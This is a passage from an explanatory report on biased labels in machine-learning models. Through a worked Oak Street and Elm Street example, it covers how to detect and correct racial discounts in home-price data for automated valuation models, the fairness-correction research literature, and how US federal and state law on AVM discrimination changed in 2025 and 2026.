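where *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ are the discount as a share of the discrimination-free price at each sale. A constant discount cancels, so resales can detect only a change in it. If the Oak Street discount fell from 15% to 7.5% over ten years while *P*\* grew by 3% a year, the recorded price would grow by about 3.9% a year. New shops or a better school could have the same effect, so even faster growth would not prove that prejudice had lowered the earlier price.

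Resale gains are more useful for comparing sellers in the same neighborhood, as Raymond did with homes that investors had bought. The comparison works because the next buyer cares where the house is, but not who owned it two sales ago.

### How much label bias would overturn a finding?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how large the bias would have to be to change a conclusion. It doesn't measure the actual bias, so readers have to judge whether a bias that large is plausible.

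*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies it to models that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The label is a new arrest, but some people reoffend without being caught. If police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones, arrests understate reoffending more for white defendants than for Black defendants. To keep the mathematics simple, Fogliato and colleagues assume that arrests correctly show which Black defendants reoffended, and that a share *α* of all white defendants reoffended without being arrested.

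Let *H* be the share of white defendants with no new arrest whom the model rated high risk, and *L* the share with no new arrest whom it rated low risk, both as shares of all white defendants. The recorded false positive rate is *H*/(*H* + *L*). The true one lies between

(*H* − *α*) / (*H* + *L* − *α*) and *H* / (*H* + *L* − *α*).

The lower limit applies if the model rated all the hidden reoffenders high risk, because those ratings were correct and only looked like false alarms. The upper limit applies if it rated them all low risk.

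Suppose 600 of 1,000 white defendants have no new arrest, and the model rated 138 of those 600 high risk. The recorded false positive rate is 23%, the same as for white defendants under COMPAS, a commercial risk score. If 120 of the 600 reoffended without being arrested, *α* is 0.12, and the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 4%, if the model rated all 120 high risk, to about 29%, if it rated none of them high risk.

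In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Its defenders replied that a given COMPAS score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races. Fogliato and colleagues found that just 20 hidden white reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10, would be enough for COMPAS to fail a standard statistical test of this claim. Some critics of ProPublica had attributed the gap in error rates to different rates of rearrest. But when the researchers assumed that both races reoffended equally often, most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders made the gaps larger.

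The method can also weaken a finding of unfairness. A model the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, in a pattern the data can't rule out, the model would pass the same test.

These limits are wide because the method assumes almost nothing about who the hidden reoffenders are. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends sensitivity analysis to other data problems, including records missing because of earlier decisions.

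### A sensitivity analysis for home prices

A similar calculation works for a home valuation model. Suppose prices in white neighborhoods are correct, and discrimination lowers prices in Black neighborhoods by a share *δ* of the discrimination-free price. If the model's estimates in Black neighborhoods differ from recorded prices by a share *e*, then

estimate / *P*\* = (1 + *e*)(1 − *δ*).

If an auditor will accept estimates up to 5% too low, the model fails once

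*δ* > 1 − 0.95/(1 + *e*).

A model that matches recorded prices exactly has *e* = 0 and fails if the discount exceeds 5%. One that overestimates those prices by 2% fails if the discount exceeds 6.9%.

Published estimates of the price gap fall on both sides of these limits. If discrimination caused the whole 21% gap that Brookings found in sale prices, both models would fail by a wide margin. With Pinto and Peter's two extra controls, the estimated gap was 1.9% in asking prices and 7.6% in owners' estimates. Both models would pass with the first figure and fail with the second. An auditor who reports that a model is fair because its errors are equal is therefore taking a position, perhaps unknowingly, on how much discrimination affects prices.

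For arrests, *α* can't exceed the share of people who weren't arrested. For prices, *δ* has no such limit, so the calculation can give the value of *δ* at which a conclusion would fail, but not a range that must contain the true value.

### Searching for individual wrong labels

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's mistake on a test example. The researchers averaged these scores over all the test examples the model misclassified, and flagged training examples with extreme scores as probable labeling errors. The method identified wrong labels in a dataset of handwritten digits and a dataset of chest X-rays.

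The search would probably help find data-entry errors in sale records, such as a price with a missing zero. It is unlikely to find a discount that affects a whole neighborhood, because it starts from the model's mistakes and such a discount doesn't cause any.

### Rents as a second measure of home value

The health care study succeeded because hospitals record illness separately from cost. Home valuation has no equally independent measure, but rent is a reasonable candidate. A tenant pays for a place to live and has no stake in its resale value. If prejudice affects buyers more than tenants, prices in Black neighborhoods should be low relative to rents.

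Suppose the Elm Street and Oak Street houses would each rent for $1,800 a month, or $21,600 a year. The Elm Street price is 13.9 times the annual rent and the Oak Street price is 11.8 times. Oak Street's lower ratio could reflect a $45,000 discount from discrimination. It could also reflect flood risk, because the owner pays for repairs after a flood and the tenant can move away. Higher property taxes, more frequent vacancies or slower expected growth would also lower the ratio.

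Discrimination can also affect rents. If tenants avoid Oak Street as much as buyers do, its rent falls to $1,530, both ratios are 13.9, and the comparison doesn't reveal the discrimination. Aaronson and colleagues found that low grades on the 1930s maps reduced rents as well as house values. But if landlords elsewhere turn away Black tenants, more of those tenants compete for homes in Black neighborhoods and push up rents there, which makes the discount on prices look too large.

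Most owner-occupied houses have no recorded rent, so an analyst has to estimate it from homes that are rented. These estimates tend to be closer to the average than actual rents are, so they would be too high for cheap houses. This alone could create an apparent discount. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) warns that semi-automated labels are especially likely to reinforce biases in training data.

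Even so, comparing prices with rents could give a minimum for the discount. An analyst would first account for owners' costs and expected growth. If prices in Black neighborhoods were still low relative to observed rents, and nothing suggested that crowding had raised those rents, the full discount would be at least as large as the remaining gap.

### Rebuilding costs

Lumber and labor cost about the same on both streets. To turn the cost of rebuilding a house into a value, an appraiser subtracts an amount for wear and age and adds the value of the land, and discrimination could affect either amount. The table shows one way this could happen if discrimination explains the whole gap between the two houses.

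| | Elm Street | Oak Street |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building the house new | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Wear and age | −$40,000 | −$55,000 |
| Land | +$100,000 | +$70,000 |
| Value | $300,000 | $255,000 |

The result equals the recorded price of each house, so the second measure detects no bias. The appraiser estimates land values from nearby sales, which already include the discount. Wear can reflect discrimination too. Brookings notes that lower wealth and home values make it harder for Black homeowners to pay for improvements or refinance for renovations. Only the first row is mostly free of these problems, but it leaves out location, where the neighborhood discount arises.

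### Which data are public

Sale prices are public in most states, and the Census Bureau publishes survey data on rents and owners' estimates of their home values, without addresses. Public federal mortgage records include applicants' race and census tract. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish loan records that include losses after foreclosure, but these omit borrowers' race and give only the first three digits of the ZIP code, so an analyst can't use them to compare losses between neighborhoods.

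Individual appraisals are harder to get. According to Howell and Korver-Glenn, the appraiser's report goes to the lender and the federal government. Illinois Realtors' *Color and Collateral* calls for research on the "vast stores of appraisal data" at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Federal Housing Finance Agency publishes summary statistics, but testing individual appraisers or repeat valuations requires the reports themselves.

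Deeds name buyers and sellers but don't give their race, so researchers often infer it from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that gaps estimated this way are mixtures of the gaps between the real groups. Suppose 80% of the sellers whom a method classifies as Black are Black, along with 10% of those it classifies as white. If the method's mistakes are unrelated to price, a true gap of 10% between Black and white sellers will be estimated as 7%. With more than two groups, the distortion depends on which groups the method confuses. Tests for a neighborhood discount mostly avoid this problem because they can use census counts of each neighborhood's residents by race.

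## Ways to correct biased outcomes, and how well they work

An analyst who suspects that discrimination affected the labels can try to keep a model from learning it, mainly by giving some training examples more weight, changing labels that look wrong, restricting the model's predictions, or limiting the features it uses. Researchers developed most of these methods for yes-or-no outcomes, such as loan approval, and not all of them work for prices.

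### Reweighting the training examples

The reweighting method of Jiang and Nachum rests on their assumption that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the true labels satisfy demographic parity, this assumption leads to a simple correction for people in the disadvantaged group:

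true odds of a positive label = recorded odds × exp(*λ*)

A single number, *λ*, applies to the whole group. The algorithm finds it by trial and error:

1. Train a model with equal weights on all examples.
2. Compare the model's rate of positive predictions for the group with its overall rate.
3. If the group's rate is too low, raise *λ*.
4. Give the group's positive examples a weight of exp(*λ*)/(1 + exp(*λ*)) and its negative examples a weight of 1/(1 + exp(*λ*)). Everyone else's examples have a weight of 1/2.
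5. Retrain the model, and repeat until the rates match.

Suppose 40 of 100 similar applicants from the group have positive labels, and the algorithm ends with exp(*λ*) = 2. It then gives each positive example a weight of 2/3 and each negative example a weight of 1/3, without changing any labels. The model therefore learns a positive rate of 57% instead of 40%.

To test the method against known answers, Jiang and Nachum took images of handwritten digits and changed 20% of the training labels to "2". They then used the method to train a model, aiming for it to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true rate. The model classified 96.2% of test images correctly, compared with 88.2% without the correction and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels.

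They also used standard fairness datasets, where nobody knows the true labels. On census income data, the violation of demographic parity fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On community crime data, the violation fell from 0.421 to 0.011, while the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. These error rates count disagreements with the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, some of the added "errors" may be corrections, but there is no way to tell how many from these results.

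### Changing labels that look wrong

In *FAIRLABEL*, Sengamedu and Pham (2023) change the labels. They train a model only on the advantaged group, then use it to predict outcomes for the disadvantaged group. If the model predicts a positive label where the recorded one is negative, they flip the recorded label. They can set the cutoff for flipping so that both groups have nearly the same share of positive labels. An optional step removes undeserved positive labels from the advantaged group in the same way.

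In housing, this would mean training an AVM on sales in white neighborhoods and using it to value houses in Black ones. It would value the Oak Street house at about $300,000, like the similar house on Elm Street. If the $45,000 gap came from unrecorded flood risk, the lower price was already right and the method would overvalue the house.

Sengamedu and Pham tested the method on artificial data with planted bias. They report that its corrections were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a baseline trained on both groups. But they also call this figure a true positive rate, which would make it the share of planted errors that the method fixed. The method did worse than the baseline on a separate error measure (20.0% compared with 11.5%), and they acknowledge that it makes more incorrect flips.

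A method for correcting biased labels can fix most of them and still make more wrong changes than right ones. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified people, and bias has turned 100 of the qualified people's labels negative. If the method fixes 87 of those labels but also flips 20% of the 500 correct negative labels to positive, it makes 87 right changes and 100 wrong ones.

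On real data, Sengamedu and Pham could measure only whether the groups' outcomes became more equal. They divided the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions by the advantaged group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. After relabeling, the ratio rose from 0.31 to 0.67 on the census income data and from 0.62 to 1.16 on the COMPAS data, where the disadvantaged group ended up with the higher rate. Neither change shows that the new labels are more accurate.

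*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) is more selective about which labels to flip. It trains a set of models on the recorded labels, without the protected trait, and lists the cases where the models disagree with the label. Starting with the strongest disagreements, it flips a label only if this brings the groups' rates closer together. It stops when the rates are within a chosen distance of each other, when it reaches a maximum number of flips, or when the remaining disagreements are too weak.

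Their test used data on fraudulent applications for bank accounts, with applicants split at age 50. They first shuffled the ages at random, which made the two groups alike on average, so equal fraud rates were the correct result. They then planted errors only in the older group.

The gain was modest even under these favorable conditions. Changing 20% of the older group's negative labels made about 10% of all labels wrong, so doing nothing would have left about 90% right. Fair-OBNC raised the share of correct labels to 92.4%. An older relabeling method reached 89.9%, and the method that Fair-OBNC modifies reached 81.3%, so neither did better than leaving the labels alone. When the planted errors were in the rare positive labels, Fair-OBNC found hardly any of them.

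### When a fairness constraint recovers the best model

Another approach is to keep the data unchanged and allow only models that pass a fairness test. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that this can make a model more accurate as well as fairer. Their test is equal opportunity, which requires a model to accept the same share of people with positive labels in each group.

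Suppose 100 people in the disadvantaged group are qualified, and the best possible model accepts 80 of them. Biased labelers then mark a random half of the 100 as unqualified. The best model accepts about 40 of the 50 who still have positive labels, which is still 80%, so it passes the test on the biased data. To pass, a model that rejected the whole group would also have to reject everyone else with a positive label, which would cause many errors if the other group is large.

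The proof needs several conditions:

- The best model accepts the same share of each group and makes errors equally often in both.
- Those errors are random.
- Bias turns positive labels negative at random within the disadvantaged group, whatever a person's other features.
- The disadvantaged group is small enough, and the true labels predictable enough.

The last condition is

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0

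where *r* is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, *η* is the best model's error rate, and *ν* is the share of the group's positive labels that bias turned negative. With *r* = 25%, *η* = 20% and *ν* = 50%, the left side is 0.40, so the constraint recovers the best model. With *r* = 60% and *ν* = 80%, it is −0.17, and the model that fits the biased data best while passing the test rejects everyone.

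Other fairness tests can exclude the best model. Equalized odds also compares how often a model accepts people with negative labels in each group. In the example, the best model accepts about 40 qualified people whom labelers marked as unqualified, and the test counts each of these acceptances as a mistake.

Reweighting can fail if records are also missing. Suppose a group has 60 qualified and 180 unqualified people. Labelers mark half of the qualified people as unqualified, and two-thirds of the truly unqualified people never enter the data. That leaves 30 positive and 90 negative labels, so the positive rate is 25%, the same as the group's true rate. An analyst who checks only the rate would change nothing, despite the wrong labels. Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal opportunity can still recover the best model in this case.

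*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to any distribution of data, provided the best model is itself fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. It is harder to establish whether real labels meet these conditions.

Fairness constraints can also make a model less accurate. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) considers two groups that are identical except that one has errors in its labels. Forcing a model to satisfy parity on these labels can reduce its accuracy for the group whose labels are correct. According to Isley and colleagues, the paper's remedy is to adjust the training objective for label errors that differ by group. They caution that such methods rely on strong assumptions about how the bias arose.

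The way researchers add bias to test data can make a correction method look better than it is. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) revisits a lending example in which enforcing demographic parity had removed every measured disparity between groups. It did so only because the added bias was the same shift for everyone in a group. With a less regular bias, the constraint gave a different result. A test on house prices would be easy for the same reason if it applied a discount of exactly 15% in every Black neighborhood.

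### What the analyst has to know in advance

Each method depends on an assumption about what unbiased labels look like.

| Method | Assumption about the true labels | Check against known true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Nachum | They satisfy a chosen fairness condition | Digits with planted errors |
| Sengamedu and Pham | The advantaged group's pattern holds for everyone | Artificial data with planted errors |
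| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Groups have nearly equal rates | Fraud data with planted errors |
| Blum and Stangl | The best model accepts equal shares of each group | None, since the result is a proof |
| *ProbLog4Fairness* | The rate of label errors is known | Artificial data, student records and face photographs |

*ProbLog4Fairness*, from 2025, doesn't require the groups to be equal, but the analyst has to supply the size of the bias. If a model learns the bias and the true labels together, many answers fit the data equally well, as with the Oak Street gap. In a test with a planted error rate of 30%, the model did best when given that rate, and small mistakes in the rate made little difference. This helps an analyst who knows roughly how large the bias is, but published estimates of the racial discount in home prices range from almost nothing to more than 20%.

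The method's most informative test used people's biased predictions as training labels. Earlier researchers had primed volunteers to underrate male students, then asked them to predict which of 856 students would pass an exam. A model corrected with *ProbLog4Fairness* predicted the actual exam results better than models corrected with competing methods. But the gap between it and a model trained on the actual results was larger than in tests on artificial data, probably because the volunteers had other biases that the correction left out.

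When the researchers scored the models against the volunteers' biased predictions instead, the competing methods appeared better. An AVM developer who chose a correction method by its accuracy on recorded prices could be misled in the same way.

### Choosing features that carry less bias

Isley and colleagues use a different approach that works with both numerical and yes-or-no labels. In their admissions experiment, the model ranked almost no women in the top fifth of applicants under the largest planted bias.

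They tried several remedies:

- **Removing signs of gender from the text.** They replaced names and pronouns, but a model could still tell men from women fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.996 before.
- **Removing the correlation between the features and gender.** This pushes a model toward admitting men and women at equal rates, even if one group is better qualified. It admitted a lower-scoring class than the best remedy did.
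- **Averaging the predictions for a male and a female version of each application.** This removes any difference between the versions, but it penalized women, whose gender had probably been standing in for qualifications missing from the data.
- **Using only features that experts consider relevant.** With the admissions staff, the researchers defined 396 features, such as coursework, grades and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them.

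The expert-chosen features worked best. They revealed little about gender, with a score of 0.62, and produced the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring classes at every level of planted bias. The model using them was less accurate than the full-text model when measured against the biased labels, but more accurate when measured against the original scores.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* also suggests that biased labels do more harm when other features reveal a person's group. The study changed positive training labels to negative for disadvantaged groups in seven datasets, then tested the models on the original labels. On the census income data, where other features almost revealed a person's gender, changing all of women's positive labels widened the gap in equal opportunity from 0.08 to 0.55. On employment data, where the features revealed much less about race, the gap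 grew only from 0.05 to 0.09. Removing the features most closely related to the group reduced the harm.

Having experts choose the features works only if the bias doesn't affect a feature they need to keep. When Isley and colleagues introduced a bias in favor of economics, business and engineering majors, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, because major was one of the expert-chosen features. Location poses the same problem in housing. Any appraiser would include it because it determines commuting time, schools and flood risk, but the racial discount also enters the model through it.

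### From yes-or-no labels to prices

Jiang and Nachum write that their method extends beyond yes-or-no labels. For prices, their assumption would mean giving more weight to a disadvantaged neighborhood's more expensive sales. But reweighting can't raise the average above the highest sale price, a limit that rarely matters for yes-or-no labels. If similar houses on Oak Street sold for $240,000 to $270,000, no set of weights could produce an average of $300,000. To reach that figure, an analyst would have to change the prices or add sales from elsewhere.

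Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, tested two corrections on 232,057 homes in San Antonio. One removes the linear relationship between the input features and the racial or ethnic makeup of a neighborhood. The other divides the continuous outcome into bands, then trains the model to balance accuracy against equal predictions across groups. They tried both corrections on six types of model and defined the groups in three ways.

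The first correction had little overall effect. The second improved the median result by about 23% on measures of whether predictions depend on the group, and by about 6% on measures that also account for the recorded outcome. But some averages got worse, including one that moved from 1.25 to 1.45 on a measure where 1 means no bias. For one type of model, both corrections generally made predictions less fair when the groups depended on ethnicity.

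The study provides little evidence about correcting price levels, because its models predicted the yearly percentage change in a home's assessed value. Almajed and colleagues chose this outcome because differences in price levels between neighborhoods could bias the models. A constant percentage discount does not affect this outcome. They also treated the county's assessments as true values.

### A corrected price for the Oak Street house

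The most direct correction for a price is to assume a discount *δ* and undo it:

corrected value = recorded price / (1 − *δ*)

The table applies this to the $255,000 sale on Oak Street. It assumes that a lender offers to lend 80% of the corrected value, and that a foreclosed house sells for 20% less than usual, or $204,000.

| Assumed discount | Corrected value | 80% loan | Loan as a share of the sale price | Lender's shortfall after foreclosure |
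|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $255,000 | $204,000 | 80% | $0 |
| 10% | $283,333 | $226,667 | 89% | $22,667 |
| 15% | $300,000 | $240,000 | 94% | $36,000 |

The sale data are the same in every row. The choice of discount alone moves the value by $45,000.

Even if the 15% correction gives exactly the price the house would sell for without discrimination, the loan could still be risky, because a lender that forecloses has to sell the house in the actual market. The borrower also takes a risk. An owner who borrowed $240,000 and soon had to move would sell for $255,000, pay perhaps 6% in selling costs, and have $239,700 left, slightly too little to repay the loan.

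This risk arises mainly in refinancing and home equity loans. For a purchase, the lender can't use a value above the contract price, so a corrected value of $300,000 would not increase the loan on a $255,000 purchase. The corrected value could prevent a low appraisal, but so could an accurate estimate of the market price.

Corrected values might become more realistic if many people used them. Suppose prejudiced buyers would pay $255,000 on their own judgment but give a published estimate of $300,000 a weight of 30%. They would pay $268,500, and a $240,000 loan would be 89% of the price. But a single lender can't count on this, and if flood risk rather than prejudice caused the gap, buyers who relied on the estimate would overpay.

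### Alternatives to correcting the price

An appraiser or AVM could search a wider area for comparable sales. Giving equal weight to Oak Street and Elm Street sales would produce a value of $277,500 without anyone having to state a discount, but this still assumes that half of the gap comes from discrimination. If the appraiser adjusts the Elm Street sale for its better location, using what buyers pay for location, the whole discount returns. A wider search can also lower values, as the government alleges happened in the Rocket Mortgage case. It makes most sense where there are too few recent sales nearby, and the appraiser should apply the same rule in every neighborhood.

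Dropping location variables from an AVM would give the two houses the same $277,500 value. A loan for 80% of that value would be 87% of the Oak Street sale price, and the Elm Street owner could borrow less than before. In practice, some of the discount would probably remain, because lot size, year of construction and building style can reveal a neighborhood, much as application essays revealed gender after names were removed. The model would also lose real information about flooding and commuting.

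A lender could instead report a range, such as $255,000 to $300,000, and state the assumption behind each end. Reporting a range is more honest than giving a single corrected figure, but more sales data would not narrow it as it would an ordinary margin of error. A cautious lender would probably still base the loan on the lower figure. It would be clearer to report two separate values, the expected sale price for lending and an estimate of the discrimination-free price for measuring lost wealth.

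The remaining option is to leave the estimate at the market price and compensate owners in other ways, such as grants, help with repairs or cheaper credit. Raising the valuation from $255,000 to $300,000 lets the Oak Street owner borrow $36,000 more, which must be repaid with interest, whereas a $45,000 grant would replace the lost value. Someone would still have to decide how much to pay and who qualifies, so the dispute over the size of the discount would continue. But if $45,000 turned out to be too much, whoever funded the grant would bear the cost, and the owner would not have the extra debt.

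If owners mainly need credit, a government could guarantee the part of a loan above 80% of the market price. On a $240,000 loan for the Oak Street house, the guarantee would cover $36,000, the lender's whole shortfall in the foreclosure example. The lender could then make the larger loan without overstating what the house would sell for, but the owner would still owe more. Whether a lender or government may legally base any of these measures on a neighborhood's racial makeup is a separate question.

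## What US law requires of valuation models

One federal rule specifically covers automated valuation models (AVMs) in mortgage lending. Since October 1, 2025, it has required lenders to guard against discrimination in the models they use, but it doesn't specify how to test for it. The meaning of "discrimination" comes from two older statutes, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Since 2025, federal agencies have retreated from part of what both statutes were long understood to cover, while several states have moved in the opposite direction.

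### Whom the AVM rule covers

Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Six agencies proposed it in June 2023 and published the final version in the Federal Register in August 2024. Four of them supervise banks and credit unions: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration. The other two are the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

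The rule applies to companies that make mortgages or package them into securities. It covers only loans on a borrower's main home, and only some uses of an AVM.

| Use of an AVM | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to make a mortgage, and on what terms | Yes |
| Changing the terms of an existing mortgage | Yes |
| Reducing or suspending a home equity credit line | Yes |
| Deciding whether to waive an appraisal | Yes |
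| Setting new values for homes behind a new mortgage security | Yes |
| Monitoring loans already made | No |
| Checking a valuation that someone has already completed | No |

For an appraisal waiver, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac is responsible for the model, because the lender only submits a price or an estimate. The rule imposes no duties on companies that build AVMs. It also doesn't cover a Zestimate that a homeowner looks up or an iBuyer's offer, although both can influence the prices that lenders' models learn from.

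### The five quality control factors

A covered company must adopt policies, practices, procedures and control systems to ensure that its AVMs meet standards designed to:

1. give users a high level of confidence in the estimates
2. keep anyone from manipulating the data
3. try to avoid conflicts of interest
4. require tests and reviews of random samples
5. comply with the laws against discrimination.

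Congress wrote the first four factors and let the agencies add others they considered appropriate. They added the fifth.

Several commenters called the rule's nondiscrimination requirement redundant because discrimination laws already applied to automated valuation models (AVMs). The agencies agreed that they did, but wanted to make lenders more aware of those laws and to create a separate duty to have controls. A lender with no such controls could therefore break the rule even if nobody had shown that its AVM discriminated. The agencies also pointed out that a single AVM can value a very large number of homes, so a biased one could do widespread harm.

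In the preamble, which explains the rule, the agencies warn that AVMs could replicate "historical patterns of discrimination", and they tell lenders to pay particular attention to the data behind a model. The agencies come close to describing label bias here, and they go further than most of the companies that have audited their own AVMs.

The agencies also argue that the fifth factor supports the first, because discriminatory bias in the data could reduce confidence in an AVM's estimates. This applies to a model that makes larger errors in Black neighborhoods. But lenders usually measure confidence by comparing estimates with sale prices, so a model whose estimates corrected for a discount in those prices would look less reliable.

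A home's location gives an automated valuation model (AVM) nearly the same information as the racial makeup of the neighborhood would. One commenter wrote, however, that AVMs can offer unbiased estimates because they aren't given a neighborhood's racial makeup.

### Objections from lenders

Lenders objected that the agencies had not told them what to test for. One commenter said there was no clear performance indicator for bias in a data set. Another, who supported a flexible rule, said people in the field disagree on how to evaluate an AVM for fair lending.

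Small lenders said they had too few loans to run a meaningful test, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose an AVM's errors have a standard deviation of 10%, and a bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between its average errors in minority and white neighborhoods. If a tenth of the bank's loans are in minority neighborhoods, it needs about 2,200 homes with both an estimate and a sale price. A bank that makes 100 loans a year on such homes would take 22 years to reach that number. Refinance loans would hardly help, since they involve no sale.

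AVM vendors could pool data from many lenders, but lenders complained that vendors keep their data and methods secret. The lenders wanted the agencies to regulate vendors directly. Some warned that community banks would go back to appraisals, which cost more, particularly in rural areas.

The agencies made few concessions. They replied that Congress had placed the duty on lenders and issuers, and that lenders remain responsible for the vendors they hire. They said lenders could work with vendors, or with an independent testing body if the industry set one up. They also argued that existing guidance covered model risk and fair lending, that each lender could choose methods that suited its size and business, and that a flexible rule could keep up with changes in technology.

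As a result, the rule does not require a fairness test or set a maximum gap between groups or a benchmark for a home's true value. One commenter asked the agencies to state baseline standards, including that compliance takes more than leaving race out of a model, and to give guidance on testing for disparate impact. The agencies did not add such standards to the rule.

A lender could adopt error parity as its only test, which the price-matching model from the Oak Street example would pass. Another lender could require equal values for comparable houses and reject the same model. Both could say they had a control system for discrimination, and an examiner who disagreed with either would have to rely on the underlying statutes.

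### The two statutes behind the fifth factor

ECOA covers every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers home sales, rentals, mortgages and appraisals. Both prohibit disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race or another protected trait. According to the AVM rule's preamble, ECOA's ban extends to the characteristics of the home's neighborhood. A lender therefore can't use an AVM that marks down a house because the neighbors are Black.

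Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Under the regulation of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), a Fair Housing Act claim of this kind has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice causes disproportionate harm to a protected group, or predictably will.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest.
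3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would serve the same interest.

HUD first issued this regulation in 2013. In 2020 it issued a replacement, which a court blocked before it took effect, and in 2023 it reinstated the original. HUD (2023) pointed out that every federal appeals court to consider the question before 2013 had accepted claims based on discriminatory effects. These included claims that a practice perpetuated segregation.

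In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 case from Texas, the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It also limited these claims by requiring plaintiffs to identify a policy that caused the statistical gap between groups, since the gap alone is not enough. The Court wanted to avoid pushing defendants into using racial quotas to protect themselves.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers disparate impact. The argument that it does rested largely on Regulation B, which implements the statute. From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in employment law, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

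These statutes determine what the AVM rule's fifth factor requires. If they cover disparate impact, a lender needs controls that check for it. If they cover only disparate treatment, a lender might need to do little more than confirm that nobody put race, or an intentional substitute for it, into the model.

### Federal changes since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the six agencies that issued the AVM rule, stopped examining banks for disparate impact.

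HUD disbanded the federal task force on appraisal bias in 2025. It also withdrew its policy requiring lenders to give borrowers with FHA-insured loans a way to request a review of the appraisal. FHFA repealed its fair lending rule for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These decisions reduced oversight but did not change either statute.

The largest change came from the CFPB, which published a new version of Regulation B on April 22, 2026. The new version took effect on July 21 and states that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

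Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the CFPB reads ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race as referring to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its decisions. The CFPB considers the earlier reliance on legislative history a mistake. It also worries that disparate impact liability could force lenders to balance outcomes by race, which might be unconstitutional.

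Under the new version, neutral criteria can violate ECOA only if they are proxies for a protected trait and someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that trait. A location variable that picks up a racial discount from sale prices would not normally meet that condition.

In a similar retreat, HUD (2026) proposes to delete its disparate impact regulation and leave the subject to the courts. It argues that the regulation no longer reflects current case law, and that since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts do not have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The comment period ended on February 13, 2026, but HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

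Even if it does, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision will still apply. HUD says the proposal would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. Since nearly every home loan that involves an AVM falls under both statutes, the fifth factor should still cover disparate impact through the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB's change matters more for credit cards and car loans, which only ECOA covers.

The federal agencies that share responsibility for enforcing the AVM rule now work under a policy against disparate impact claims. Banks had feared that borrowers would use the rule to sue, because the CFPB put its part of the rule in Regulation Z, which implements a law that lets borrowers claim damages. The CFPB replied that its authority for the AVM rule came from a different law. A borrower who believes an AVM's valuation was discriminatory would therefore probably have to sue under the Fair Housing Act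 or ECOA.

### State enforcement and lawsuits

State attorneys general can also enforce the AVM rule, and some reject the new federal position. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued on September 17, 2026, 14 of them maintain that disparate impact remains part of federal and state law and that agencies can't rewrite statutes. The guidance covers housing and lending, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

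The guidance creates no new duties, but states have their own laws. Greenberg Traurig names New York and Illinois as states where courts and agencies have allowed disparate impact claims over credit. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California legislators have passed a bill to step up the state's enforcement.

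New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025. State officials say its provisions on automated decisions apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on September 3, 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) says the association objects that a challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. The lender also has to prove that no less discriminatory method was available, whereas HUD's regulation requires the plaintiff to prove that one was.

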